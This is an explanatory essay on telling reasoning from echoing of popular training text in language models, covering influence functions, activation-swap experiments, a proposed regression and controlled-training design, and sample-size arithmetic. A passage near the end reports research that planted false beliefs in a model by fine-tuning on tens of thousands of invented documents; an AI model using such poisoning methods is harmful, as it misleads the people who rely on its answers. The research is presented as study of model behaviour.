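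The most influential documents for the factual questions often contained the answer. Those for the mathematical questions almost never did, but they tended to show how to do that kind of problem, for example with a formula for the slope or code that computes it. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers. We would expect this if the models had learned a method and applied it to the numbers in the question.

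*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), by Xinyi Wang, Antonis Antoniades and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It counted phrases that models' outputs shared with their training text and found that factual questions showed the strongest signs of memorisation, while translation and reasoning produced more new text. Anyone can now do a simple version of this search with OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. It takes a response from one of the institute's open models and finds long passages that appear word for word in the model's training data, which contains trillions of tokens, usually within seconds. But a match doesn't show that the passage caused the response, and a search for exact words misses paraphrases, as it does when researchers look for leaked test questions.

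Influence functions do more than match words, but their estimates can be poor. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed badly on most of the tasks it tested. Each estimate also describes the effect of slightly changing one document's weight in training. If a thousand documents state the same opinion, each may have little influence, even though removing all of them would change the answer.

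Ruis and colleagues found that the models relied less on any single document when they did mathematics than when they recalled facts. But a popular opinion also comes from many documents, so when the question is about opinions, relying little on any single document isn't a sign of reasoning. Researchers have to read the influential documents to see whether they state the conclusion or only show how to reach one. On the question of who should get a printed kidney, many documents would contain both a method and a conclusion, because people who argue about transplants explain how to weigh waiting time against years of life and then say who should come first.

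### Swapping an unspoken step

Looking inside the network is a more direct way to find silent reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts so the pattern represents the concept in general rather than its use in one sentence.

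The main experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* resembles changing a premise, but the researchers edit the model's activations instead of the prompt. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't name the animal, but the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the other activations alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

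If the model had memorised the whole sentence about webs with its ending, swapping in the "ant" pattern should not make it answer 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" pattern might already contain a bit of "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. To work, the swap of the intermediate concept had to happen earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have used the concept before it had computed the answer.

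In longer calculations, the intermediate results appear in order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. Inside the network, 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers.

### Recall and inference inside the network

The same tool can help distinguish inference from more routine processing. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's "Spanish" pattern with its "French" one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The concept "Spanish" appeared in the readout during both tasks, so seeing a concept inside a network is not enough to conclude that it produced the answer.

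They also removed the ten strongest of these patterns at each point in the text, apart from words the model was about to output. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero. The model could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, find facts in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A good score on multiple-choice questions may therefore be weak evidence of reasoning, since a model can evidently do well on many of them without the patterns that its multi-step reasoning depends on.

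The line between recall and inference is less clear than this suggests. Anthropic's researchers class recalling a single fact among the tasks that don't need these patterns, yet replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answer when it was asked for the capital of France. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the matching answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The model can probably find the capital by more than one route. If the pattern is missing, the word "France" in the prompt is enough, but a pattern for China can override the prompt. A successful swap therefore shows that a concept can determine the answer, but showing that the answer normally depends on that concept also requires removing it and checking whether the answer changes.

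Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that models recall a fact through several paths, and that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get the fact wrong. So if switching off one path leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have been using that path.

### Dead salmon and partial maps

Methods that look inside a network can also find things that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random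 weights, which have learned nothing.

The spider experiment is less likely than most to give a false positive, because it predicts a particular new answer in advance, and a random network would almost never produce that answer. An informal replication, *small models have a global workspace*, shows why the prediction matters. In the two GPT-2 models tested, the lens found the unspoken concept in 13 of the 22 two-step questions they answered correctly, but swapping that concept for another never produced the answer that matched the new one. In the base version of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, the swap worked for 18 of 37 questions. The samples are small, but anyone who only read off the concepts would have thought that GPT-2 was using them.

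A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the concept or the lens may have picked out the wrong pattern for it. The J-lens covers only single-token concepts, which leaves out most legal and moral ideas, and its readings are noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) introduced a revised lens that discards the noisiest data and finds intermediate concepts more reliably.

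Researchers have found it difficult to fully explain how a model works. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full understanding of neural networks but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). By contrast, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata also argues that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable flaws in their design and in the tools used to study them. Even if that is right, researchers who know what each neuron does may still not know how billions of them produced one answer.

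A researcher can test a single answer without a full account of the network. For example, a model might be asked whether a diner should leave a tip if the owner keeps all tips and her only aim is to get her waiter more money. If the model answers "no", the researcher could replace its internal pattern for "owner" with the one for "waiter" and leave the prompt unchanged. If the answer changes to "yes", and removing the "owner" pattern also disrupts the original answer, then that answer depended on who gets the money. If the answer stays "no" even when the researcher changes the prompt so that the waiter keeps the tips, there is no reason to look for the inference, because the answer doesn't depend on who gets the money.

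## Designing an experiment that could decide the question

Most of the experiments described so far change one thing at a time, such as a rule, a language or a step of written reasoning. A study that varies both the premises and the popularity of the answer can estimate how much each affects the model's answers. Researchers can run such a study on any model, and they can learn more if they also control its training data.

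### One study with its predictions fixed in advance

The researcher starts from the two-by-two design and writes several hundred new arguments, including valid and invalid ones with both popular and unpopular conclusions in each group. In law, she can vary popularity by using majority, minority and invented rules, as the state-law study did. She writes each argument in several wordings, measures how popular each conclusion is, and has people answer the questions to find badly written ones.

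Before testing any model, she publishes her scoring rules and the result that each explanation predicts. Otherwise she could choose her analysis after seeing the answers. Three measures of popularity, four languages and two ways of counting refusals already allow 24 analyses. If popularity had no effect and the analyses were independent, at least one would still reach significance at the 5% level 71% of the time. (Analyses of the same answers overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.)

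She then fits one equation to all the answers:

log-odds(answer) = a + b × validity + c × popularity + controls

The left side is the log-odds that the model accepts the conclusion. Validity is +½ if the conclusion follows from the premises and −½ if it doesn't. Popularity is the log-odds of the conclusion's share of the training text, or of the best available substitute for that share. A conclusion that 80% of passages support has a popularity of ln(80/20), or about 1.39, and one that 20% support has a popularity of about −1.39.

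On this scale, a model with a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1 accepts each conclusion exactly as often as the text supports it. If c is well above 1, the model exaggerates the majority view, as it does when it always outputs its most probable answer. If b is 4, validity multiplies the odds of acceptance by e⁴, or about 55. Here are the acceptance rates of three invented models, all with a = 0.

| Model | b | c | Valid, popular | Valid, unpopular | Invalid, popular | Invalid, unpopular |
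|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 4 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Echoes | 0 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Does some of both | 3 | 0.5 | 90% | 69% | 31% | 10% |

The term a is the model's general tendency to accept conclusions. The belief-bias gaps in Poddar and colleagues' work were misleading because they did not account for this tendency.

The controls include features such as the number of premises, the language and the order of the answer options. They should leave out anything that popularity could change, such as the length of the model's written reasoning, because controlling for that would hide part of popularity's effect.

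The equation also needs random effects for question and wording, which represent how much easier or harder a particular question or wording is to accept than the other terms predict. The regression estimates how widely these effects vary and widens the uncertainty of b and c to match. A study of several models can add a random effect for each model, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* did for ten.

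The effect of popularity may also vary between subjects, so c should have a separate value for each one. A model that repeats popular opinion about euthanasia but reasons about leases can have the same average b and c as a model that popular opinion sways slightly on every subject.

A small c may also come from a poor measure of popularity. In ordinary linear regression, if half the variance in the measured popularity is noise, the estimated coefficient is half its true size, and this kind of regression behaves similarly. For facts, *LMEnt* (2025) lists several rough measures in use, including the number of documents on a subject and how often two terms occur together. If c is small with one measure and large with another, the small value is probably due to a poor measure.

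It is better to report b and c separately than to combine them. The SemEval competition on syllogisms ranked systems by a single score, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives as

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

With both quantities in percentage points, a system with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 10 scores about 26. Guessing by coin flip gives 50% accuracy and no content effect, so it scores 50.

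### How many questions it takes

Suppose a model accepts 85% of valid arguments with popular conclusions and 75% of those with unpopular ones. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The number of independent questions she needs in each condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 247

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single answer in the two conditions, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of questions needed. In the regression, the gap between 85% and 75% is 0.64 in log-odds. If the two kinds of conclusion have 80% and 20% support in the text, that gap corresponds to a c of about 0.23.

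A small study can miss a real effect of popularity, so failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. The researcher should say beforehand how close to zero c must be for the effect to count as negligible. For example, she could require the whole 95% confidence interval for c to lie between −0.25 and 0.25.

Matched pairs reduce the number of questions needed. If each argument comes in two versions with the same logical form, one with a popular conclusion and one with an unpopular one, a hard form tends to lower both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it applies equally well to two versions of a question. With a correlation of 0.4 between the versions, the variance in the bracket falls from 0.315 to 0.191, so 150 pairs are enough, which is 300 questions instead of nearly 500.

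Repeated answers don't count as new questions. Suppose the researcher asks 25 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6. Her 250 answers are then worth only

250 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 39

independent ones. Translations have the same problem. MGSM, a mathematics test, consists of 250 problems in ten languages. Miller found that its true standard error was 1.88 times the one obtained by treating all 2,500 items as independent, so they were worth about 700. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that makes these corrections.

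A few repetitions still help. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable answer. In a true-or-false version of the same example, doing so triples the variance between questions. It would also inflate c.

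### Controlling the training text

So far the researcher has only measured popularity. Popular conclusions may also be simpler or use more familiar words, and she cannot control for every such difference. She can solve this by choosing the text the models are trained on. Several teams have carried out parts of the experiment proposed here, but no published study appears to combine them all.

Suppose the training text describes an invented port, Calder, and an invented boat, the *Heron*. Some documents state that every boat in the Calder fleet has an entirely red hull, and others that the *Heron*'s hull is entirely blue. It follows that the *Heron* isn't in the Calder fleet. The researcher also adds documents whose authors say whether it is. The share who say it is in the fleet is 10% in one model's training text, 50% in another's and 90% in a third's, and the rest deny it. A fourth model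 is trained on the premises but on no documents that discuss whether the *Heron* is in the fleet. The models are otherwise identical, as modern twins of vintage models are meant to be.

| How often the model says Calder | 10% of authors | 50% | 90% | Claim never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes in proportion | 10% | 50% | 90% | No prediction |
| Always echoes the majority | 0% | Either answer | 100% | No prediction |
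| Reasons, with 5% slips | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The fourth model shows whether a model of this kind can draw the inference. If it can't, the other three may follow the authors only because they can't draw it either.

The experiment needs more than one claim, and four models can cover hundreds. The claim about the *Heron* might have 10% support in model A's training text and 90% in model B's, while another claim has the reverse. If every claim appears once at each level of support, differences in quality between the models cancel out. The premises should prove half the claims and refute the other half. If they refuted every claim, a model that denied everything would look like a perfect reasoner.

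The authors on the two sides have to be equally reliable in everything else they write. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that, in a collection of news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model can therefore learn that a page with one falsehood probably contains more. If the authors who say Calder also get other things wrong, a model could reject their claim without using the premises about hulls.

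The researcher should ask each question both with and without restating the premises. A model that succeeds only when the question restates them can make the inference but doesn't find or combine the premises by itself. She should also test decisions, for example by asking which port's harbour master to call about a fault on the *Heron*. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching truthful ones. The false documents pushed a model's choices in a game towards the wrong answer even where it still answered a direct question correctly.

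The researcher should repeat each training run and test the models at several points, because one run tested only at the end could mislead. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used surprising truths (a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year) and common misconceptions to test whether models track what is true or what sounds true. The models moved back and forth between the two during training instead of steadily improving.

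### Should a reader ignore the majority?

A majority of independent authors can be good evidence, as it can with Condorcet's voters. If each author writing about the *Heron* is right 70% of the time, and nine say Calder while one denies it, the odds in favour of Calder rise by a factor of (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880. A reader who knew nothing about the hulls should follow the majority.

This is why the experiment uses claims that can be proved or disproved from the premises. If the premises are true, the *Heron* can't be in the Calder fleet, however many people say it is. But the majority opinion might still be evidence against a premise. If nine in ten authors place the boat in the Calder fleet, the premise that its hull is blue may be false.

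The experimenter should therefore ask the model to *suppose* that every boat in the Calder fleet has an entirely red hull and that the *Heron*'s is entirely blue. The authors' beliefs then have no bearing on the answer. If a model follows the majority when asked plainly, but not when asked to suppose the premises, it may be weighing testimony sensibly. If it follows the majority in both cases, it is repeating their opinion, provided that the fourth model can draw the inference.

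The researcher can also make copies of one author's text the only support for a claim, to check whether a model counts each copy as separate evidence. A careful reader would discount the copies. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting documents in the prompt. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information reversed this preference.

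### Varying how much of the text is false

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) ran the closest real experiment to the 10%, 50% and 90% design in *Layer of Truth*. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion weights each, on text about 52 facts. They varied the share of the text that gave a false answer, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% and above, more than 55% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which is inconsistent with its results.) Typically, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither option. If we assume this share was always 30% and exclude those answers, false answers made up about 10%, 43% and at least 79% of the rest, close to the shares of false text.

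We would expect this result from echoing, but these models had little alternative to echoing. Nobody can work out which animal runs fastest from the question alone, and the added text contained no premises that settled it. The models could still produce arguments. When the researchers asked for a justification early in training, a model supported a false atomic number for helium by saying that helium has four protons.

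In mathematics, a model could work out the answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models from scratch on problems that each appeared with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying the frequencies. When the errors all followed one false rule, this preference disappeared. The model preferred the false rule's solution in 72% of comparisons when that rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of comparisons when it supplied 80%.

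These models also followed the majority. But they were trained only on this text, and nothing in it contradicted the false rule, so a consistent false rule was just another kind of arithmetic to them. The models were also weak, and those with up to 86 million weights never solved a multi-step sum correctly.

Krestnikov's work shows how scoring can mislead. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the other half contain ten different errors in equal numbers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%, so the correct solution wins every head-to-head comparison even though the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper after correcting for problems like this. To avoid the problem in the *Heron* experiment, the authors who are wrong should all name the same port. If they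 don't, the researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers.

### Planting and removing beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false beliefs in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. For each belief, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents and as many ordinary web pages. The model then gave 450°F instead of 350°F as the temperature for baking cakes, for instance, and used 450°F when it wrote code for an oven. Telling it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles weakened most such beliefs only slightly.

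In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference either. In one case the model mentioned that the common advice is to bake a cake at 350°F, then settled on 450°F. But a model can't work out the right temperature for a cake by thinking longer, or whether a certain golfer turned down an offer, another of the planted facts.

The planted claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law is more informative, because much of the physics a model has learned contradicts it. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The model could refute the claim, but whether it did so depended on the question. This is a reason to ask about the *Heron* in several ways.

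The invented documents also gave supporting details for each false claim, whereas the proposed experiment keeps the refuting premises visible. Slocum and colleagues found that the model learned the claims equally well whether the documents attributed them to well-known institutions or to nobody in particular, although the source would be expected to matter to a reader who weighed testimony.

With real claims, a researcher can remove text instead of adding it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model forget a known result and anything that would reveal it, then asking the model to derive the result from basic axioms and checking the attempt with a proof checker. The removal has to be thorough. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), deleting every Persian sentence that named both halves of a fact left one measure of recall at 30.1%. Deleting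 every sentence that named the fact's subject lowered it to 24.4%, about the same as for the English base model. Using invented boats avoids this problem because the training data has no text about them to delete.

A researcher can reduce the cost of the experiment by repeating only part of a model's training. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to go back to a saved stage, change selected documents and repeat only that part. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a full-scale version, pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on differing amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, which suggests that the make-up of the text can change a model's conduct as well as its factual answers. Some of the effect survived post-training,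 so the researcher should test her models both before and after that stage.

### Reasoning outside the training text

The *Heron* experiment works only if the models can combine premises in ways their training text doesn't. Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University doubt that models can do this. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), they trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch, only on letter puzzles with written steps.

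The puzzles used two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models solved every puzzle that used a combination of operations from the training text. In another test, the models had seen three of the four possible pairs, and the researchers tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but got the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases.

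Applying the operations in either order turns APPLE into CCYRN, but the intermediate string differs. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer but the wrong intermediate step. They had apparently repeated the steps they knew. They also failed on puzzles with more or fewer letters than those in training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution (the range of problems that the training text covers).

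The models failed on the missing combination at first, but learned it quickly when it was included at a rate of about 1.5 examples in 10,000. The original text contained only a few fixed pairs, so it did little to train the models to treat the two operations as separate. Ordinary text combines the same words and ideas in many different ways.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that results from a model with about 600,000 weights are weak evidence about large ones. He adds that these puzzles require only computation, with no choice between approaches, and that the study doesn't compare the models with people, who also do badly outside their field. The objection about size is weaker against the full set of experiments, which includes the 3-billion-weight models and shows similar trends in fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion weights. But a large model trained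 only on letter puzzles would still lack exposure to the variety of ordinary text.

The paper's example from a commercial model is also out of date. A Gemini model had worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered the question correctly. The AI proofs of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with a general claim that written reasoning fails outside familiar problems.

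The Arizona State results show that a small model trained on narrow text may be unable to recombine steps it has learned. In the *Heron* experiment, such a model would follow the majority because it had no alternative. The researcher should therefore train models of several sizes on varied text, and compare how strongly they follow the majority only at sizes where the model that never saw the claim answers correctly. If c shrinks as those models grow, large models echo the majority less than results from small ones suggest.

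### What each result would support

The first four rows of the table concern the regression on existing models, and the rest concern the models trained on controlled text.

| Result | What it supports | Commonest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large b, c near zero | Reasoning | The answers leaked into the training data, or the measure of popularity is poor |
| b near zero, large c | Echoing | The arguments are too hard for the model, so it falls back on what is plausible |
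| Both large | Reasoning that popular opinion sways | The model reasons on some subjects and echoes on others |
| Both near zero | Neither | The model misunderstood the task or gives one answer to everything |
| Answers follow the share of authors, even when the question says to suppose the premises | Echoing | The model can't draw the inference, in which case the model that never saw the claim fails too |
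| Answers follow the share only when the question doesn't say to suppose the premises | Sensible use of testimony | The model doesn't recall or combine the premises unless the question states them |
| Answers stay correct at every share | Reasoning | The authors who made the false claim were less reliable in other ways |
| Answers are correct at 10% and 50% but wrong at 90% | Reasoning that a large enough majority overrides | The model echoes the majority, and a slight bias decided the answers at 50% |
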